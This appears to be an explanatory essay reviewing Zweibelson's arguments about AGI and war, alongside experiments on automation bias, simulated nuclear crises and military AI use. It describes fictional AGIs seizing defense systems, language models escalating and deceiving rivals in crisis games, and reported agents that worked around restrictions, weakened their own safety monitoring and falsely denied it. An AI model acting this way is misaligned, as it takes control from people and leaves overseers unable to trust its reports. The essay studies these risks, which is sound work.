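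Zweibelson adapts the eschatological view, giving technology the role that believers give to God or the working class. AGI might destroy humanity's ability to make war, or it might change life so completely that people would have nothing left to fight over. Either way, the wars fought during the rapid advance in technology, which he thinks could begin as soon as 2030, might be the last. He applies the same idea to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of other intelligent life, suggesting that a strong enough AI may destroy or transform every species that builds one. He admits that this speculation has little merit in a discussion of national security.

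Rapoport described eschatology as a belief some people hold when they fight, but Zweibelson wants democracies to plan with it in mind. This is a problem because people who are sure that a final battle is coming have little reason to compromise and some reason to attack early. Zweibelson also calls the upheaval unavoidable while insisting that humanity has one chance to get its strategy right. If strategy can change the outcome, the future is less fixed than an eschatology requires.

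The cataclysmic view may fit his stories better, because hardly anyone in them wants a last war and it comes about through fear and haste. A government that thought of AGI conflict as something like an epidemic would at least join its rivals in looking for ways to prevent it.

### Two stories about 2030

The 2026 essay opens with a story in which OpenAI announces an early AGI in late 2026. China follows in 2027 through theft and reverse engineering, and the US government seizes the American systems under emergency powers. One US policy rule forbids any AGI from harming a person of any nationality. By 2030, the systems have produced nearly a century's worth of progress in medicine, spacecraft and missile defense.

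The American AGI then begs for access to all defense systems, arguing that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart. This is an extreme form of the pressure to delegate that Zweibelson described in *Whale Songs*. On 27 May 2030, the American AGI takes total control. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI estimates the threat at almost 100 percent and responds, and the two destroy each other along with nearly all advanced technology. The rule against harming people apparently holds to the end, but it doesn't protect the things people need to live.

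In the closing story, OpenAI's system finds cures for 423 types of cancer in March 2030, and hunger and disease recede within months. In June, China announces its own AGI and prepares to invade Taiwan. Almost overnight, 80 percent of Taiwanese people lose the will to resist. In July, Russia, which is far behind, explodes four nuclear devices in orbit because it believes an attack is coming, and every satellite is lost within days. The United States and its allies then set up a defensive network of balloons run by AI. Twenty-seven leaders promise human control, and a week later the network's operators lose access to it.

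Both stories are illustrations, and they leave out the events his argument depends on. He does not say whether American leaders granted the AGI's request or it took control against their will. He also does not say whether the AI, an enemy or a software fault locked out the operators of the balloon network.

The Taiwan example is the most useful part of the argument. In it, outsiders notice that the 20 percent who still want to resist tend not to use certain social media or have much access to computers. Investigators could follow up this clue by comparing people who had seen certain material with similar people who had not, and looking for a sudden difference in opinion. They would have to allow for age and income, since the old and the poor might have resisted anyway. A government could prepare for this sort of phantasmal war by running regular surveys and keeping some channels of communication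 offline.

The two systems in the opening story are supposed to be much wiser than people, yet they choose a fight that destroys them both. An ordinary theory of war may explain this better than Zweibelson does, although he writes that no existing philosophy of war will apply to AGI beyond human control. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a bargaining model that scholars use for wars between states. Fighting harms both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both should prefer to it. They fight when they misjudge each other's strength or cannot trust each other's promises.

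Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100 points. The stronger side would win a war six times in ten, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. The stronger side can then expect 50 points from war and the weaker side 30, so both do better with any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70. But if the weaker side wrongly believes it would win seven times in ten, it expects 60 points from war. The two sides now expect 110 points in total, so no division of 100 can give both as much as they expect from fighting.

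Goldstein argues that such misjudgments are especially likely between humans and AI, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to see how it reasons. Promises would also be hard to trust. Two AIs that were each about to become much stronger might have the same trouble. Goldstein writes about AI with broadly human abilities, so the model may fail for a superintelligence, but Zweibelson gives no reason to reject it in advance.

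### Boomers, doomers and groomers

Zweibelson uses his three camps mainly to sort other people's views rather than to state his own. He is most critical of the boomers, who expect AI to stall, and he regards their confidence that humans will always stay in control as wishful. He allows, though, that progress might stop if developers run out of useful training data. At the end, he writes that perhaps all the camps are right, or none.

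Zweibelson takes from Bostrom the ideas of the singleton and the "treacherous turn", in which an AI goes against its makers' wishes. From Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he takes the point that developers grow an AI instead of assembling it. An engineer cannot point to the numbers, among billions, that made an AI choose badly, the way a mechanic can find the part that made a car's brakes fail. He also quotes their picture of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

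Amodei hopes that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, including cures for most cancers. He also wants democracies to set the terms for introducing powerful AI. Aschenbrenner argues that the United States must win the race to build superintelligent systems and protect its laboratories from spies. He proposes using weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor the stronger ones.

Not all of these positions are compatible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so it does not matter which country builds it first, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei think this matters enormously. Zweibelson takes his sense of danger from Yudkowsky and Soares and most of his policy from Aschenbrenner, but he does not explain why the policy still makes sense given that danger.

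### Racing with a lead

Zweibelson wants the United States and its allies to reach AGI one to two years before anyone else. A lead of three to six months might be too short for the leader to be careful. To gain the longer lead, he would restrict exports of advanced chips, sanction China and Russia, keep important data centers on American territory and guard laboratories against theft. He also wants an international body to limit dangerous work, though he doubts authoritarian states would obey it.

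He warns repeatedly that "irresponsible, rushed, and reckless actions" could destroy humanity as quickly as losing to a hostile regime. This doesn't quite contradict his call to race, since the purpose of the lead is to buy time. If the leader needs 12 months to test a system before making it more powerful, a six-month lead would force it to skip half the testing or let its rival catch up. With an 18-month lead, it could finish the tests and still be six months ahead.

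Whether this works depends on the chance that the winner can control what it builds. Racing is pointless if that chance is close to zero, and the singleton paradox mostly disappears if it is close to one. The policy makes sense only if control is uncertain and extra time makes it considerably more likely. Zweibelson needs an argument for this, but his claim that no lesser mind can contain a greater one suggests the opposite.

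His measures also conflict with each other. By his own reasoning, a country that sees itself losing the race may be tempted to attack before it is too late. Export controls and a growing American lead would give China more reason to believe it is losing, and for longer. An agreement to limit AGI research would also need inspectors, who would have to visit the laboratories he wants to seal off.

His view of such agreements has become a little more hopeful. In 2023, he called an alliance to prevent singletons his "most far-fetched" scenario. He argued that humanity had never held back from such a technology and that AI left no physical trace like a nuclear program's. In 2026, he observes that AGI seems to need large data centers, advanced chips, a lot of power and rare specialists, which other countries could watch. He compares a possible agreement to nuclear nonproliferation but notes that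 this one would have to come before anyone built the "bomb". The 2026 argument is a better starting point than his earlier pessimism and deserves more than the few paragraphs he gives it.

Zweibelson's argument about the race also assumes that China's leaders will use AGI to hasten a worldwide Marxist revolution, a claim for which he cites his own book, *Reconceptualizing War*. According to MINT Lab, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of a US–China race to AGI comes largely from the West and could become self-fulfilling by excusing shortcuts on safety. In public, China puts more weight on economic modernization and on rules for military AI. Governments don't announce all their plans, so this doesn't prove that China isn't racing. But a policy this dangerous should be based on evidence about Chinese AI programs, which a general account of Marxism cannot provide.

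### Jon Lindsay's criticism

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Zweibelson's argument about superintelligence. The closest thing to one is *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), which appeared in November 2025, less than three months before Zweibelson's essay, and does not mention him. Jon Lindsay compares talk of AGI among security experts to a religious prophecy in which a godlike machine arrives on a predicted date, saves the faithful and destroys everyone else. Zweibelson then named his own philosophy with the word "eschatology", which Lindsay had used as a criticism.

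Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, also accuses writers on AGI of contradicting themselves. In logic, someone who accepts a contradiction can prove anything. He finds such contradictions in a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and others, in which AI brings both order and chaos, and both certainty and ignorance.

This objection applies to only part of Zweibelson's argument. Saying that AGI could bring paradise or extinction is no more contradictory than saying that a coin could land heads or tails. But the objection does apply where he calls AGI's thinking incomprehensible and then predicts what it will do. He has a partial defense, since a beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without being able to predict the moves. Likewise, he may reasonably expect a superintelligence to gather resources and resist interference, since these help with almost any goal.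 The same defense cannot support his claims that it would move against a rival "at all costs" or prefer deception to battle, because those claims predict how it would pursue its goals.

Lindsay is also suspicious of motives, because AI companies, defense contractors and the offices that buy weapons can all gain from both hopes and fears about AGI. He names Aschenbrenner's essay as an example of writing that describes AGI in these terms. Zweibelson relies heavily on the essay without testing its claims against someone who disagreed.

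Lindsay's own forecast is much too confident. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero because, he argues, computers do not care about anything and so cannot take over the judgment that guides a war. The rapid rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam makes such certainty hard to defend. A machine can also be dangerous without caring about anything, as a missile is. His point about caring is a better argument for keeping people responsible for a war's goals than for theView that machines will never plan a war better than people do.

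His argument is stronger on the dangers he considers more likely, including leaders who start wars because they expect too much of their AI and officers who rely on it so heavily that they lose the habit of thinking for themselves. These dangers are compatible with his fears about superintelligence, but they call for remedies other than a race to AGI, such as realistic tests of what the software can do and training that makes officers work without it.

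## What experiments and military use show about human judgment

Zweibelson reports no experiments, but other researchers have tested how soldiers respond to machine advice and how language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. Journalists have described how American forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran, and AI companies have disclosed cases in which their systems misbehaved. None of them set out to test Zweibelson's theory, so they offer only indirect evidence about it.

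### Soldiers who receive machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

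For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" and none of the expected deference. The aversion was strongest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and weaker when the system's recommendations came with explanations.

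In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. More detailed information closed the gap. The project's plan, in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left it equally open whether people would defer to the machine or prefer human analysts.

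This is good evidence against the idea that officers automatically approve whatever a machine recommends. But it compares trust in machines with trust in people and doesn't measure whether anyone checked the recommendations enough. Suppose officers approved 60 percent of the strikes that human analysts recommended and 50 percent of those that a machine recommended. They would show aversion to the machine even if only 30 percent of the strikes deserved approval. The participants also judged imaginary strikes, without the fatigue of a long campaign or a superior waiting for an answer. And better explanations make people accept more advice, which helps only when the advice is right.

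Early reports from Gaza suggested much less caution, describing Israeli operators who had only seconds to judge each target from Lavender, a system for identifying suspected fighters. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders made the most important human decision when they chose that level, before any operator saw a name.

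Kahn and colleagues ran their own experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey of nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change the answer.

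In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the civilians. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate, using a statistical model, that wrong advice misled cadets 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. Cadets also weighed the advice by its likely quality, as a good supervisor should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them.

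Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The true figure is probably much lower. They say they looked for rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, so about 520 of the easier rounds would have had any advice at all. They count 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as rejecting advice.

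The finding that cadets resisted bad advice is more secure, but their task had a right answer visible on the screen, which commanders rarely have. The civilians had also taken part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. In addition, the design could not detect errors of omission. The experiment gives little support to Zweibelson's argument about speed, since the cadets usually resisted bad advice despite having only seconds to look at each aircraft. However, there were only ten aircraft, far fewer than a drone swarm would have, and the cadets did not have to judge them all at once.

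### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If commanders did hand decisions to machines, it would matter how the machines behaved. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games that lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action at the same time, from a list of 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew. The models often used nuclear weapons:

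| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game. No model ever picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

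Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. This would be a serious problem for a government that gave a machine command because time was short. But Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

The models also deceived each other. When little was at stake, Claude's actions matched its public signals 84 percent of the time, but once a crisis became nuclear, it often went further than it had announced. Payne had given the models their roles and a contest to win, so they were deceiving each other in pursuit of an assigned goal, as a chess program does when it sets a trap. That is different from the independent scheming that Zweibelson fears.

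These percentages don't measure the chance that a machine would start a nuclear war. Each model took a side only 14 times across the 21 games, so Gemini's 7 percent comes from a single game. No humans played for comparison, and no model had to persuade allies, generals or a frightened public. The rules provided for a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless.

A much larger study shows how far the results depend on the design. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) varied the countries and wording in 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9 percent of answers.

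The gap between the two studies may be smaller than it looks, because Payne's games gave each model many chances to escalate. If a model had a 5 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of earlier turns, it would have about a 64 percent chance of using one at least once in 20 turns. The models and scenarios also differed, so the number of turns can explain only part of the gap.

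Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options had changed. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An officer who asks such a model once may mistake its answer for a settled judgment when a second try would produce a different one. Hill and Blair's proposed safeguard, in which a human steps in when several machines disagree, would have the same problem. If an army required five runs of one model to agree, a human would have to step in on more than half of these prompts.

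Developers have since released stronger models, which may be steadier or less aggressive. These simulations are a reason to test a model many times before letting it advise anyone. They cannot show whether a general would follow a model's advice or a government would give it authority.

### AI in the war with Iran

American forces used AI to find and rank targets in Iran at great speed. Task & Purpose quotes a sworn declaration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the military used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) cites the *Washington Post* for a figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The article also says the military combined Anthropic's Claude with Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and that this depended on decades of investment and on skilled staff. Kahn and colleagues note that before the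 war, 20 people using Maven in an Army corps had matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about one every three minutes. But if 20 people had shared the reviewing around the clock, each would have had almost an hour per target, and planners can study fixed sites such as air bases long before a war begins. The pace alone therefore does not show whether people had time to think about each target, or whether they did. To find out, an investigator would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

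Shereshevsky is more worried about what happens when every review is lawful. The laws of war permit attacks on military targets but do not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. In his example, human analysts might identify 100 targets in a year, and an AI system 50 in a day. Officers could examine each target properly and still cause far more destruction than before. He developed this argument with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. It is theoretical, and he allows that armies might pursue widespread destruction without AI. But approving targets one by one can obscure the decision whether to go on attacking at all.

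Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes parts of human judgment gradually moving deeper into targeting systems. It traces this shift to experiments in the 1930s and 1940s, so on this view AI continues an old trend.

### The Chinese ship

A less dramatic use of AI may have come closer to starting a new conflict. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because intelligence indicated it carried components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to the summary of CNN's story in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which also relies on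 CNN, adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked the chatbot to analyze the ship's manifest.

The story rests on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately comment, and CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying. Other outlets, including Semafor, repeated the account without independently confirming it. In Semafor's *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, Ruberry (2026) linked it to wider fears about careless use of AI. One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war", but a boarding might also have ended in a diplomatic protest.

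If CNN's sources are right, people made every decision. An analyst used the chatbot's answer, forces prepared to act on the resulting report, and officials stopped them. People had time to discover the mistake, so the machine was not too fast to supervise, and nothing suggests it had an aim of its own. The most likely explanation is automation bias, although the analyst may have checked the answer and still missed the error.

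The incident also raises a possibility the experiments did not test, that officers may not know when information comes from a machine. Participants in the experiments knew whether advice came from a person or a machine, and the Israeli personnel trusted the machine less. But once an analyst has put a chatbot's mistake into an intelligence report, the mistake can reach a commander as the work of a human analyst. If the officers who prepared the boarding did not know that a chatbot was involved, any wariness they had about machines could not have protected them. Annett and Giordano's concern about software that shapes a decision before the officer sees it fits this case better than Zweibelson's concern about speed.

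### What the rules require of people

Kahn and colleagues cite Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2023, as American policy on human oversight of force. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set a single level or require a person to approve every shot, so a human on the loop, who supervises the weapon, may satisfy it. It applies only to weapons, so it does not cover a chatbot that reads a ship's manifest.

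An international declaration on military AI addresses the problem more directly. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. It urges states to reduce the risk of automation bias by training people who use AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits. The West Point results give some reason to think such training could work, though the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways.

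According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is slight evidence against Zweibelson's suggestion that rivalry will push governments to delegate even these decisions, but peacetime promises are a weak guide to what governments would do in a war. The promises also don't cover what the human reads before deciding, so a president could keep sole authority to launch and still rely on an assessment that contained a chatbot's mistake.

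### Agents that exceed their instructions

Evidence from outside war is more relevant to Zweibelson's claim that a capable machine may stop serving its user's purposes. Two companies have disclosed unintended actions by their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it.

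An agent that gets around obstacles to finish a task, as in these cases, could also get around a limit that a commander had set. Filler argues that commanders can exercise control in advance by setting such limits, but that depends on systems staying within them. The false denial is worse, because a supervisor who asks an agent what it has done needs a true answer.

But exceeding instructions while doing an assigned task is different from having a purpose of one's own. OpenAI said that its agents' behavior might be harmless over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Either can make an agent dangerous, but the remedies differ. Clearer limits and better training may be enough for an agent that is too persistent, while an agent with its own long-term aims might learn to follow the limits only when someone is watching.

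### Speed, deference and independent aims

This evidence is mostly about deference to machines rather than speed, and it gives Zweibelson's argument about command only mixed support. In the reported incident with the Chinese ship, people relied on a machine when they had time to check it, but they recovered in time. The experiments suggest that soldiers do not defer to machines uncritically by default.

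Neither experiment tests the slow change he predicts, in which people cooperate with a machine until they no longer understand what it is doing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reliable machines may therefore weaken people's habit of checking them. A useful test would have officers work with a very accurate system for several months, insert a few serious errors without warning, and measure whether the officers caught fewer over time. It should include advice relayed by a human analyst, since that is how the error about the ship seems to have spread.

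The superintelligence Zweibelson fears would have aims of its own and be able to keep people from stopping it. Payne's models competed in a contest he had set, and the companies' agents were working on tasks people had given them. Stronger evidence of such aims would be an agent that pursued the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks, even when this made it worse at those tasks. Researchers would also have to rule out that the apparent aim was just a flaw in its training, such as a habit of collecting permissions because they had often been useful before.
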